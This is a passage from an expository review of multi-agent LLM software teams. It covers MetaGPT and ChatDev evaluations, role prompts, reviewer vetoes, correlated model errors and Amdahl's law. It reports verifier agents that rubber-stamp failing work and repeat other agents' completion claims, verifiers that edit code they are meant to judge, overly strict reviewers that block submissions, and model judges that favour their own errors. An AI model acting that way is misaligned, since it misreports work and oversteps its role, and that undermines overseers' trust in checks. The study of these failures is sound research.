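Once a script had removed the text around the code, a single reply from GPT-4 did about as well as the whole team without test runs. The half-point difference is less than one exercise out of 164 and smaller than the variation among the five GPT-4 runs. Removing the text shrinks the full team's lead over GPT-4 from 18.9 points to 4.7, or from 28.2% to 5.8% in relative terms. Nearly all of the remaining lead comes from running the code, which a single agent can also do.

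This comparison is not exact, since the team and the reruns may have used different versions of GPT-4. Several other baselines in the paper came from an earlier study by other researchers, with that study's prompts and scripts. Such details can matter a lot. In the reruns, adding an instruction to reply only in Python raised GPT-3.5 from 35.7% to 57.7%, a bigger change than any the paper attributes to the team.

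HumanEval is also a poor test of a software team. Its exercises already specify the function's name, inputs and expected output, so a requirements document and a system design add little.

### Whole programs

Hong and colleagues therefore assembled SoftwareDev, a set of 70 requests for complete programs, such as "Create a snake game." They compared MetaGPT with ChatDev and three other systems on seven of these requests. People graded each program from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless) and counted the corrections it needed, each of which could change up to three lines of code.

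| Average per program | ChatDev | MetaGPT without running code | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executability, 1 to 4 | 2.25 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Human corrections | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| Tokens | 19,292 | 24,613 | 31,255 |
| Lines of code | 77.5 | 194.6 | 251.4 |
| Tokens per line | 248.9 | 126.5 | 124.3 |
| Running time in seconds | 762 | 503 | 541 |

MetaGPT's programs worked better and needed a third as many corrections. Repeatedly running and fixing the code hardly changed the grade, but it cut corrections from 2.25 to 0.83 while using 27% more tokens. This makes sense because test runs typically expose errors such as missing imports and wrong names, which a person can fix in a line or two.

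The paper's productivity figure, tokens per line of code, is less informative. ChatDev used 19,292 / 77.5 = 248.9 tokens per line, and MetaGPT used 31,255 / 251.4 = 124.3. MetaGPT used 62% more tokens on each program, but it looks twice as efficient because its programs were more than three times as long. If ChatDev had written the same game in twice as many lines, its score would have improved without the game being any better. Two of the seven requests, for a spreadsheet viewer and a customer database, even call for a concise program that is "not over-designed".

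Seven programs are too few to support a firm conclusion. ChatDev matched MetaGPT on the spreadsheet program, where both scored 4, and scored one grade lower on Snake. It received the lowest grade on the 2048 game and Brick Breaker, where MetaGPT's programs were flawless. The grades for the seven tasks average 3.9 for MetaGPT and 2.1 for ChatDev, slightly different from the 3.75 and 2.25 in the main comparison. The tasks also seem to have been easier than most, since MetaGPT without test runs scored 3.67 on them and 3.36 on all 70. Hong and colleagues give no ChatDev result for the full set.

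ChatDev's own evaluation reverses the ranking. Qian and colleagues compiled 1,200 software requests and ran both systems on GPT-3.5. Of ChatDev's programs, 88% compiled and ran, against 41% of MetaGPT's. Human judges preferred ChatDev's program in 88% of comparisons and MetaGPT's in 8%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 57% and 37.5%. ChatDev also used fewer tokens, 22,949 against 29,279, and did better on MetaGPT's own measure, tokens per line of code, with 159 against 191.

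The choice of model may explain part of the reversal. When Hong and colleagues replaced GPT-4 on five SoftwareDev tasks, MetaGPT's executability fell from 3.8 to 2.8 with GPT-3.5 and to 1.4 with DeepSeek Coder 33B, an open model. The two groups also measured different things. Qian and colleagues had no automatic way to check whether a program did what the user wanted, which is a higher standard than whether it starts. Each group may also have known best how to run its own system. Together, the two evaluations don't show whether documents or conversations work better.

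### Taking roles away

The paper's most direct evidence for dividing responsibilities comes from an experiment in which Hong and colleagues started with the Engineer alone and added every other role except the QA Engineer, step by step.

| Roles | Lines of code | Cost | Human corrections | Executability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 83 | $0.915 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Engineer, Product Manager | 112 | $1.059 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
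| Engineer, Product Manager, Architect | 143 | $1.204 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Engineer, Product Manager, Project Manager | 205 | $1.251 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| All four | 191 | $1.385 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Spending 51% more turned two programs that did not work into two flawless ones. The effect is large, but it was measured on only two tasks, so the step from 2.0 to 2.5 means that one program went up by one grade.

The Architect and the Project Manager seem to depend on each other. Adding the Project Manager to the Engineer and Product Manager left executability at 2.0, although the programs grew from 112 lines to 205. Adding the Architect instead raised executability only to 2.5, but adding both raised it to 4.0. This fits the procedure, in which the Project Manager turns the Architect's list of files into tasks.

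Hong and colleagues conclude that the roles are effective, but each added role also brought another document, at least one more model call, more tokens and a longer program description for the Engineer to start from. Any of these could have produced the improvement. Like CAMEL's evaluation, the experiment does not compare the team with a single agent that goes through the same steps with the same budget.

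The documents are more likely to be the main cause than the extra tokens, because the Engineer alone used two-thirds as many tokens as the full team and still produced nothing that worked. A prompt like "Create a snake game" leaves almost everything open, and a written plan makes the model decide on the rules, files and functions before it starts to program. This may not require a separate agent.

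ChatDev's evaluation includes a cleaner test of role prompts. Qian and colleagues removed the role descriptions from all prompts and kept the phases and conversations. The overall quality score fell from 0.395 to 0.221, more than when they removed any other part. This score is the product of three measures: the share of programs without placeholders, the share that run, and how closely the code matches the request. The share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%.

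The role descriptions in ChatDev contained more than job titles, however. The programmer's description included a preference for graphical interfaces, and without it the programmer wrote only programs that run in a text window. The reviewer's description included an instruction to look carefully for bugs, and without it the reviewer's comments became vague. Both are instructions about the work, which a developer could just as easily put in a single agent's prompt.

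### MetaGPT and ChatDev by 2026

HumanEval and MBPP no longer separate good systems from very good ones. The system in *Meta-Agent* (2026), which builds agent workflows automatically, solved 99.4% of HumanEval and 89.6% of MBPP with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 96.0% and 84.6% with the small model GPT-4o mini. Popular coding benchmarks also overlap with the public text on which developers train models, and models score higher on the overlapping exercises. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) treats the successor benchmarks HumanEval+ and MBPP+ only as "legacy anchors" to earlier work.

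Mieczkowski and colleagues ran the original 2023 MetaGPT code with two modern models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on three tasks: analysing an unfamiliar dataset, repairing a library with planted bugs, and extending a text-processing library. Every team had five agents and up to 40 rounds, and attempted each task ten times with each model. MetaGPT's average accuracy was 34%. A lead agent with four workers reached 70%, five equal agents without a lead reached 74%, and the researchers' own system, LATTE, reached 80%. In LATTE, the agents revise a shared plan of subtasks as they work.

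In successful runs, MetaGPT used about as many tokens as the lead-and-worker teams (397,000 versus 379,000) but took about twice as long. LATTE used 148,000 tokens.

Mieczkowski and colleagues blame the fixed order of MetaGPT's procedure. MetaGPT decides which files to write and what goes into them before any code runs, and it cannot change the plan afterwards. In the debugging task, the agents cannot know which functions are faulty until the tests run, and MetaGPT scored 32%. A team with a lead agent that also had to keep to its first plan scored 44%, while the two teams with the most freedom to adapt, LATTE and the five equal agents, solved the task every time.

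The fixed plan does not fully explain MetaGPT's results, though. For the library extension, all the required functions were known in advance, and the team that kept to its first plan matched LATTE at 40%, while MetaGPT scored 6%. Mieczkowski and colleagues mention another cause: MetaGPT put files where its Architect had decided, which was not always where the task required them. Hong and colleagues built MetaGPT to write new programs from a short request, whereas two of these tasks began with existing code. The results therefore show more about how badly the 2023 procedure transfers to other work than about whether it still suits the work it was made for.

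In October 2026, the newest version on the MetaGPT package page was 0.8.2. The latest news on the page is from February 2025, when DeepWisdom launched MGX, a commercial product that builds software from users' descriptions. The company renamed it Atoms in January 2026. Cheng reports in *From MetaGPT to Atoms* that the product still has agents in roles such as researcher, product manager and engineer. Also in January 2026, ChatDev's developers turned it into a general platform on which users assemble their own agent teams without writing code. According to OpenBMB's *ChatDev 2.0 Release*, the virtual software company remains available only as a legacy version.

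DeepWisdom organises its own staff differently from MetaGPT's agents. Its founder, Wu Chenglin, told an interviewer that rigid divisions of labour had created hidden costs in earlier jobs. Its core team of fewer than 15 people works across interfaces, servers, algorithms and testing to minimise handoffs.

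## What role instructions change in an agent's work

A role prompt can give an agent a label, a capability or a decision right, and most teams give all three in the same few lines. For the reviewer in the Snake team, the sentence "You are an expert game tester" is a label, a test runner that the other agents lack is a capability, and permission to release the game or send it back to the programmer is a decision right.

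An experiment that deletes a whole role prompt cannot show which part of it mattered. The tests of ChatDev and MetaGPT, for instance, removed practical instructions or documents along with the job titles. Later researchers varied labels, capabilities and decision rights separately, which makes it possible to test two of the premises behind agent teams. The role premise, that a role prompt improves the work it names, involves labels and capabilities. The checking premise, that a separate checker catches what the maker misses, also depends on decision rights, because a checker's opinion changes the result only if the checker can block the work or get it changed.

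### Job titles

Studies of whether giving a model a role improves its answers have produced conflicting results. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, put 2,410 factual questions to models from four families, with and without a persona (an assigned identity) in the standing instructions, and found that personas brought no improvement. *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) tested reasoning tasks and found that, on most of twelve benchmarks, models that first took on a role did better than models given only the question or the usual instruction to think step by step. The paper attributes this to role-play triggering step-by-step reasoning. If so, the persona helps by keeping the model from answering too quickly, and expertise has little to do with it.

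Personas change what a model writes. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 personas and, as a control, 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant". Results varied more across personas than across rewordings, in every model and on every dataset. In *Principled Personas* (2025), expert personas usually helped or made no difference but occasionally did harm, while irrelevant details such as a name or a colour often made results worse, even in the largest models.

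*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. A model learns facts and basic reasoning in its first training on large amounts of text, and it learns to follow instructions and formats in later training. A persona is an instruction, so it can help with tasks that depend on style and format but interfere with recall. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks scored out of ten, long expert personas raised the score for extracting information by 0.65 points and lowered the score for coding by 0.65. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, every expert persona lowered accuracy, and the shortest one did the least damage. The lower coding score raises doubts about the role prompts in CAMEL, MetaGPT and ChatDev, which all tell a model that it is a programmer.

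The largest gains appear in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models, most of them small or old by 2026 standards, on seven benchmarks. The prompt told the model that it was an expert, such as a mathematician or physician, and should use this expertise to think step by step. Accuracy rose by up to 44 percentage points.

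That figure comes from Gemma 3 12B on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five possible answers, where accuracy rose from 23% to 67%. The starting score was close to the 20% expected from guessing, but the same model solved 85% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K without any role, so it could probably already do the algebra. The scoring script looked for the first token in the reply that had the form of an answer, so the role may have changed how Gemma presented its answer more than how it reasoned. Elsewhere the effects were smaller or negative. GPT-4.1 gained seven points on OpenBookQA, a test of common knowledge, and lost one on GSM8K. Phi-4 fell from 73% to 40% on OpenBookQA.

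Role labels don't reliably take ability away. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (2026) measures how often a model playing an educational role solves problems that should be too hard for that role. When the prompt only named the role, a Gemma model solved 84% of these problems and a Qwen model 90%. Explicit rules about what the role could not answer reduced these rates to 37% and 43%. So, in a team, a planner told not to program can still program, and sometimes will.

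### Tools and procedures

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, compared labels with capabilities on the same task. A single agent using GPT-4o mini had to write a program that learns from a table of data and predicts one column, such as the number of stars in Yelp data. They ran the program and scored its predictions. They tested the agent on five datasets, with each of four job titles (data scientist, researcher, data analyst and engineer) and with no title.

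Besides the job titles, they tested two kinds of capability. One was an expert procedure, which gave instructions describing how a data scientist would work through the problem. The other was a tool that reported what was in the data, such as each column's type and number of missing values, without advising what to do next. The F1 scores below combine precision (how many of the program's positive predictions are right) and recall (how many of the true cases it finds) on a scale of 0 to 100. Where the four job titles led to different scores, the range covers all four.

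| What the agent received | WiFi | EU-IT | Yelp | Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 37.3 | 35.0 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| A job title | 37.3 | 34.8–35.0 | 41.9 | 65.0–65.8 |
| Expert procedure | 67.0 | 36.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| Expert procedure and a job title | 64.3–67.0 | 38.8–40.3 | 100 | 94.5–95.0 |
| Data tool | 62.0 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 64.6 |
| Data tool and a job title | 62.0–78.6 | 18.7–32.7 | 38.9–41.0 | 64.6–65.7 |

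The job titles had no effect. Many scores match to the decimal, which suggests that GPT-4o mini wrote much the same program whatever its title. On the fifth dataset, Utility, where the agent had to predict a number, the error was also identical with every title. Asking the agent to make its own plan first didn't help either.

The expert procedure more than doubled the score on Yelp and added almost 30 points on WiFi and Volkert. The perfect score for predicting Yelp star ratings is suspicious and may mean that one of the columns reveals the answer, so the size of that gain deserves some caution. The data tool helped only on WiFi. It hurt performance on EU-IT because, according to the researchers, it drew the model's attention to columns it could not use.

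Orogat and colleagues conclude that a capability helps only when it constrains the workflow. Their results don't quite fit this, since the tool prescribed no workflow and still raised the WiFi score by at least 25 points. Their advice to give an agent a tool when it lacks information and a procedure when it lacks a method fits better. They ran each configuration once, and the spread among the titles in the last row (the "engineer" scored 75.9 on WiFi and 18.7 on EU-IT) is probably mostly noise. They also warn that models that follow instructions more closely than GPT-4o mini may respond differently.

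A single agent could get the same benefit in this experiment by following the procedure and using the tool. Separate agents matter when only one of them may have a certain capability, for instance when a tester must not be able to edit the code it tests.

### Several perspectives in one model

Role labels might still help a team if they make agents approach the same problem differently. *TeamLLM* (2026) reports such a case, in which several language models took roles borrowed from human teams to work through multi-step, open-ended tasks. Without the roles, the same number of models did worse but still beat the baseline, so part of the gain came from having more models and part from the roles. Some of the scores rewarded originality and variety of ideas, where different perspectives should help most.

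Different perspectives may not need different agents, however. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Minds*, tried to combine several roles inside a single model that answers once. As a language model processes a text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers at each of its layers, and these numbers are its activations. The researchers ran questions through the model with a role description and without one, and averaged the difference in the activations:

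v = average over questions of [h(role + question) − h(question)]

Here h stands for the activations at one of the model's middle layers. The result v is a steering vector, a direction in which the role pushes the model's internal state. Adding v to the activations reproduces some of the role prompt's effect without the prompt itself.

Zeng and colleagues started from vectors for seven roles: mathematician, software engineer, data scientist, logician, teacher, sceptic and doctor. They then trained an enlarged set of vectors e₁, e₂, … together with a small router, which reads each question Q and decides how much of each vector to use:

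v_Q = w₁(Q)·e₁ + w₂(Q)·e₂ + …

The router mixes only a few vectors and gives the rest a weight of zero. For a medical question, it draws mainly on the vectors that began as the teacher, the sceptic and the doctor. The model's own parameters do not change. The researchers compared this method, called Mixture of Roles, with role prompts and multi-agent systems on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and medicine.

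| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 65.9% | 69.7% |
| Role in the prompt, mean of seven roles | 66.6% | 69.8% |
| Mixture of Roles | 69.3% | 71.5% |
| Debate between agents | 68.6% | 71.6% |
| AgentVerse, a multi-agent framework | 69.3% | 72.4% |

Written roles added less than one point. The mixture roughly matched the multi-agent systems while using about a twentieth as many tokens. Comparing it with the written roles is partly unfair, because the figure for written roles averages over all seven, including unsuitable ones such as the doctor for algebra, while the router picks suitable roles for each question. Training also explains part of the gain. On Llama, a trained prompt with no roles reached 68.0%, which closed more than half of the gap between no role and the mixture.

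Zeng and colleagues list as a limitation that, after training, the vectors may no longer represent the professions they started from. The method also needs access to a model's activations, so it can't be used with models available only through a company's interface. On questions that a model can answer in a single response, two small models gained about as much from the trained vectors as from a conversation between several agents. The experiment doesn't cover long tasks with tools.

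### The right to submit an answer

Yang and colleagues ran the most careful experiment so far on what roles do inside a working team. They tested the decision rights that a role gives an agent, which the studies above do not examine.

One language model plays the Planner, the Executor and the Reviewer. The study tested three open-weight models, gemma-4 31B, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B. Gemma-4 and gpt-oss each attempted 1,600 competition problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark, and Llama attempted 400. Gemma-4 and gpt-oss also attempted 574 college science problems from SciBench.

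A team has six rounds for each problem. In each round, the Planner, Executor and Reviewer each write a message. If the Reviewer approves, the team's answer goes to an evaluator, a copy of gpt-oss-120b that is given the correct answer. The evaluator either passes the answer, which ends the run, or fails it and sends back a hint. If the Reviewer does not approve, the answer does not go to the evaluator, and the next round begins without any outside information.

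For the comparison, Yang and colleagues removed only the role instructions, keeping the three agents, the speaking order, the six rounds and the evaluator. All three agents got the same short prompt, which told them to continue the work together, give a current best answer and say whether it was ready to submit. The third agent, in the Reviewer's old position, still decided whether to submit.

The role prompts divided the work. All three agents gave their own answers in at most 12% of first rounds with role prompts and in at least 85% without them. Most of this change came from the Planner. Gemma-4's Planner never stated a final answer with its role prompt and did so 98% of the time without it. The role-free prompt asked every agent for an answer, so some of the difference reflects that request.

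Dividing the work did not improve first-pass accuracy, the share of problems on which the first answer is right. Gemma-4 scored 80.2% both with and without roles, Llama scored 30.8% with roles and 31.6% without, and gpt-oss scored 71.3% with roles and 76.3% without. Yang and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss did better without roles because its answers vary from one attempt to the next, so three full attempts give it more chances to be right, but they did not test this.

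Assigning roles made teams less likely to correct a wrong first answer in all five combinations of model and benchmark. On Omni-MATH, gemma-4 corrected 22.2% of its initially wrong runs with roles and 60.9% without, and its final accuracy was 84.6% with roles and 92.1% without. Of the 236 problems that both teams first got wrong, 89 were corrected only by the team without roles and 4 only by the team with roles. The gap was narrower on SciBench, where gemma-4 corrected 25.4% of its initially wrong runs with roles and 41.9% without.

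The Reviewer caused most of this gap by holding answers back. On problems that gemma-4 first got wrong, the team with roles submitted 1.27 answers per problem and the role-free team 3.20. The team with roles used up all six rounds without submitting anything in 84 of its 316 runs on these problems, and in 205 of 276 runs with Llama. The Reviewer's prompt forbade approval in a round that had just received a fail, but that rule applied to only 19% of gemma-4's refusals on Omni-MATH. In later rounds where the Reviewer was free to approve, it refused 75% of the time, while the third agent in the role-free team refused 4% of the time. Yang and colleagues think that an agent told to criticise will look for faults.

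To check this explanation, they ran the team with its role prompts unchanged but sent its answer to the evaluator after every round, whatever the Reviewer decided. They did this once, with gemma-4 on 400 Omni-MATH problems, and reran the ordinary team on the same problems.

| gemma-4, same 400 problems | First-pass accuracy | Recovery | Final accuracy | Verdicts per problem first answered wrongly |
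|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles, Reviewer decides on submission | 77.3% | 19.8% | 81.8% | 1.44 |
| Roles, answer submitted every round | 76.8% | 61.3% | 91.0% | 4.20 |
| No roles, with feedback | 79.5% | 54.9% | 90.8% | 3.34 |

Forced submission raised recovery from 19.8% to 61.3%. The Planner still planned and the Reviewer still criticised, but the Reviewer could no longer veto an answer. The damage had come from this power to withhold answers, not from the agents' role labels or duties.

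The roles did not make the team worse at using feedback. When Yang and colleagues cut each role-free run short so that both teams had received the same number of verdicts, recovery was practically equal, at 0.9 percentage points higher with roles (95% interval −1.4 to +3.3). The comparison is rough because the team with roles had often received only one verdict, in which case neither run could recover and the pair tied automatically. This happened in 141 of gemma-4's 236 pairs on Omni-MATH and 242 of Llama's 250. A flaw in the scoring also worked against the team with roles, and correcting it raises the difference to 2.9 points in that team's favour.

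Another version of the experiment shows how easily a test of roles can mislead. In most prompts, the evaluator's feedback is inserted through a slot in the role instructions, so deleting the instructions also deletes the feedback. When Yang and colleagues removed both, gemma-4's recovery fell to 5.1%, compared with 22.2% for the team with roles, which made the roles look helpful. But the agents without feedback mostly repeated their answer because they had no indication that it was wrong. When a team does worse without its roles, the cause may therefore be something else that was removed with the prompt.

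The main limit of the experiment is that the evaluator had access to the right answer. The experiment therefore represents work with a reliable outside check, such as a program with a good set of tests, and not work where nobody can tell whether the result is correct. The only penalty for a failed submission was the round it used, so the design favours whoever submits most often. Each run ended at the first correct answer, so the experiment could not show whether later revisions would have spoiled it. The answer appeared word for word in at most 2.3% of failing verdicts, but the researchers did not check whether the hints leaked part of it.

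The key comparisons are also exploratory. Yang and colleagues added the role-free team with feedback after they had fixed their dataset and analysis plan, though they wrote down the comparison's design before collecting its data. The forced submissions come from a single run with one model on one benchmark. The effects on gemma-4 are unlikely to be due to chance because they are very large, and a second, independent run of its role-free team gave similar results. It is unclear how far these effects carry over to stronger models or to tasks with tools.

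### Roles that an agent cannot break

A prompt cannot force an agent to stay in its role. Yang and colleagues also tried a version that restricted what each agent could see or write. The Planner had to fill in a form with no field for an answer, the Executor received only the finished plan, and the Reviewer could accept or criticise the Executor's answer but not write one. The Planner never gave a final answer in this version, but a judge model still found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of the first rounds it examined, since an agent with no place to write an answer can still work out the whole problem.

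The form also made the Reviewer less strict. Llama's team submitted more often, and its recovery rose from 1.4% to 13.9%, close to the role-free team's 14.7%. But the models sometimes failed to produce a valid form, and a run ended without a result after several failed attempts. For this reason, 8% of runs with gemma-4, 10% with gpt-oss and 17% with Llama were unfinished. Final accuracy changed by −2.3 points for gemma-4, −0.5 for gpt-oss and +1.8 for Llama, and only gemma-4's loss was statistically significant. Leaving out the unfinished runs would turn all three results into gains, but it would also hide the method's failures.

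*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) enforced roles through the operating system rather than only through the prompt. Its Planner can read the full requirements but cannot change any files. The Executor can edit and test the code but sees only a short brief and what the Planner passes on. The Verifier reads the requirements and the evidence and decides whether the work passes. On 25 tasks with models from three companies, pass rates with these enforced roles were statistically indistinguishable from pass rates with roles that existed only in the prompt.

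The Verifier tried to edit the Executor's code 256 times when only prompts set the roles, and 72 times when the roles were locked. The pass rate alone would not reveal this difference, even though the Verifier in the prompt-only team was often rewriting the work it was supposed to judge. Enforcement thus seems to do little for the quality of the work, but it matters when somebody needs to rely on the check being separate.

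### Whether a checker shares the maker's errors

Unlike Gemma-4's Reviewer, which was too strict, the Verifiers in *TeamBench* were too lax. Kim, Kim and colleagues tested each submission with a script and found that the Verifiers approved 49.4% of those that failed and rejected fewer than 19% of those that passed. The approval rate for failing submissions was 36% with GPT-5.4 Mini, 60% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77% with Gemini 3 Flash. Counting runs in which the Verifier gave no verdict lowers the overall rate to 22.3%. With Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the Verifier raised the team's average score by 5.5 points.

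In many of these cases the Verifier had not really checked the work. Haiku often approved it without opening the evidence, and Gemini often repeated the Executor's statement that the job was complete. Better instructions might fix this. A harder problem to fix is that a Verifier running on the same model as the Executor may examine a mistake carefully and still find nothing wrong.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes by comparing the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, while random choice would give 13%. Models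 from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even from different companies.

These errors come from models that answered separately, but they also affect checking. A checker that would have given the same wrong answer has no basis for rejecting it. Kim, Garg and colleagues demonstrated this by using one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overestimated models weaker than itself, especially related ones, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. Similarly, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

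*Verification Mirage* (2026) tests whether a checker is especially lenient towards its own model's errors. This is harder to test than general leniency, because a lenient checker accepts every model's errors. The study had six models judge their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. After statistically adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the study still found that judges favored their own errors. Shared blind spots or a familiar writing style could explain this preference.

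The consequence for a team is simple to calculate. If the maker is wrong with probability q, and the checker misses a share β of the errors, then even if the maker fixes everything the checker reports, a share

q × β

of the results is still wrong. With 20% errors and a checker that misses half of them, 10% remain, and further rounds with the same checker do not help much, because the remaining errors are the ones it cannot see. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) puts forward a version of this as a conjecture for systems in which a cheap model keeps learning from a checker's verdicts. It also predicts that checkers from the maker's own model family leave more errors behind. A test that runs the code has no such blind spot for the errors it covers, which helps explain why running the code did more for MetaGPT than reading it.

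Using a different model as the checker helps less than one might expect. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models as reviewers of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Opus, each with five planted errors. An Opus reviewer that started with a fresh history and saw only the finished text did hardly better than one that reviewed its work in the same conversation, with F1 scores of 28.6 and 27.1. GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than the fresh Opus reviewer, and the cheaper Gemini model scored below both.

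The reviewers found partly different errors. One review by Opus and one by another model together caught 56.7% of the planted errors, against 42.7% for two reviews by Opus. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Song also could not confirm that all the records of the Opus reviews were unedited model output, and excluded one suspicious run. A more important limitation for the question of shared errors is that the mistakes were planted. An experiment with Opus's own mistakes would be a fairer test of whether it overlooks them, and might well show a larger advantage for an outside reviewer.

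### When a strict reviewer is worth having

Whether a reviewer should be able to block work depends on what a wrong submission costs and what the team would learn from it. Suppose a piece of work is wrong with probability q. The reviewer stops a share d of the wrong work and, by mistake, a share f of the right work. Releasing wrong work does damage L, but it also brings back feedback worth V. Holding back right work costs D, and the review itself costs C. The veto pays if

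q × d × (L − V) > (1 − q) × f × D + C

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a wrong answer did no damage and returned a useful hint, so L was close to zero and V was large. This makes the left side negative, so giving any reviewer a veto would not have been justified, however good its judgement.

Letters to clients, payments and changes to a running database are different, because L is large and nobody sends back a hint. With error rates like those in *TeamBench*, d is about 0.5 and f at most 0.19. If one piece of work in five is wrong, and we ignore the resources the review uses, the veto is worthwhile once a wrong release does about 1.5 times as much damage as holding up a right one. If only one in twenty is wrong, a wrong release must do about seven times as much damage. A better maker therefore needs a more accurate reviewer or higher stakes to justify the same veto. If the maker and the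 reviewer run on the same model, d is lowest for the errors that the maker tends to make.

A team can also keep the reviewer but remove its veto. In the run with forced submission, the Planner and the Executor could still use the Reviewer's comments, but the evaluator made the final decision. Yang and colleagues recommend this arrangement when outside feedback is reliable and affordable, and advise designers to send that feedback to every agent that can act on it. When outside checks are expensive, such as those that need a human reader or a laboratory test, a strict reviewer saves money by requesting fewer of them. Yang and colleagues did not measure these savings, so it is still unknown when they outweigh the lost chances to recover.

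## Which tasks gain from being divided

The splitting premise is that dividing a task helps because several agents can work at the same time and each has less to read. The gain from working at the same time has an upper limit, which depends mostly on the task. Computer engineers worked out this limit in the 1960s, when they wanted to know how much faster a program would run on several processors.

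### The limit on parallel work

Suppose one agent needs 100 minutes to build a large Snake game with many levels. It spends 10 minutes on work that has to happen in sequence, settling the rules before designing any levels and joining the levels at the end. It spends the other 90 minutes building levels that do not depend on one another. Five agents who split the levels evenly finish them in 18 minutes, so the whole job takes 28 minutes, about 3.6 times as fast as one agent.

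Gene Amdahl described this limit for processors in 1967. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up S of n workers on a job of fixed size as

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

where p is the share of the work that can run in parallel. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before, however many workers there are. If only 30% of the work can run in parallel, five agents need 70 + 6 = 76 minutes, which is a speed-up of 1.3. Hiring more agents hardly helps. Even an unlimited number would still need the 70 minutes, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 1.4 for this job and 10 for the game with many levels.

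p is about zero for the small Snake team of planner, programmer and reviewer, because each agent waits for the one before it. The law then gives a speed-up of about 1 for any number of agents.

Amdahl's law also assumes that coordination costs nothing. In a decentralised team, however, going from five agents to ten more than quadruples the number of pairs that can talk. As an illustration, assume that every channel in use adds one minute to the 100-minute job. The speed-ups for the game with many levels are then:

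| Agents | No coordination cost | Every pair communicates | All communicate with one orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 0.5 | 2.9 |

The one-minute communication time is made up, but the pattern does not depend on it. Past a certain team size, every extra agent makes the team slower, and that size is much smaller when every pair of agents communicates. In that case, twenty agents take twice as long as one. On the job where only 30% of the work can run in parallel, ten agents that all communicate with each other would take 118 minutes, longer than a single agent.

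### Teams of one to five programmers

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams of language models are subject to the same limit. The paper, which is separate from the one that reran MetaGPT, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, eight months after a preprint that describes the experiments.

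A distributed system is a group of computers that work on one job and exchange messages. Each computer knows only its own part, works at the same time as the others and can fail, and the same is true of agents in a team. The researchers drew two predictions from the theory of such systems. The dependencies between subtasks should determine how much a team can speed up. How a team assigns work should involve a trade-off: agents given subtasks centrally stay out of each other's way but have to wait for the slowest one, while agents that choose their own can take over from a slow teammate but send more messages and interfere with each other more often.

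The test used three programming jobs: a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data and a library for drawing vector images. Each job had 20 subtasks, each a Python function with its own tests. The researchers varied how many functions depended on earlier ones. In the most parallel version, 18 of the 20 were independent. In the mixed version, 10 formed a chain, and in the most serial version, 16 did. In the mathematics library's chain, the variance function calls the mean function, which calls the sum function. Teams consisted of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, and each combination ran five times.

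In the first experiment, a script assigned the subtasks before the start, giving each chain to a single agent. The speed-ups followed the predicted order. On the most parallel jobs the typical speed-up was 2.19, where the law's limit is 1.8 for two agents and 3.6 for five. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash stayed significantly below the limit, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. The most serial jobs, where the limit is 1.2 for five agents, gained almost nothing.

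The journal version's abstract makes a stronger claim than the preprint, presenting team scaling as following the classical laws. The results support only the narrower claim that Amdahl's law sets an upper limit on each task's gain and correctly ranks tasks by that limit. It does not predict how far below the limit a particular model will fall.

In the second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks and discussed the choice.

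| Median result | Subtasks assigned beforehand | Agents choose for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests along the way | 4 | 19 |
| Extra time of the slowest agent, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The typical self-organising team therefore took longer than a single agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's files, or started functions that depended on code not yet written. In one run with Gemini, three agents all claimed the same function in the first round. One planned to round its numbers to two decimal places and another to three.

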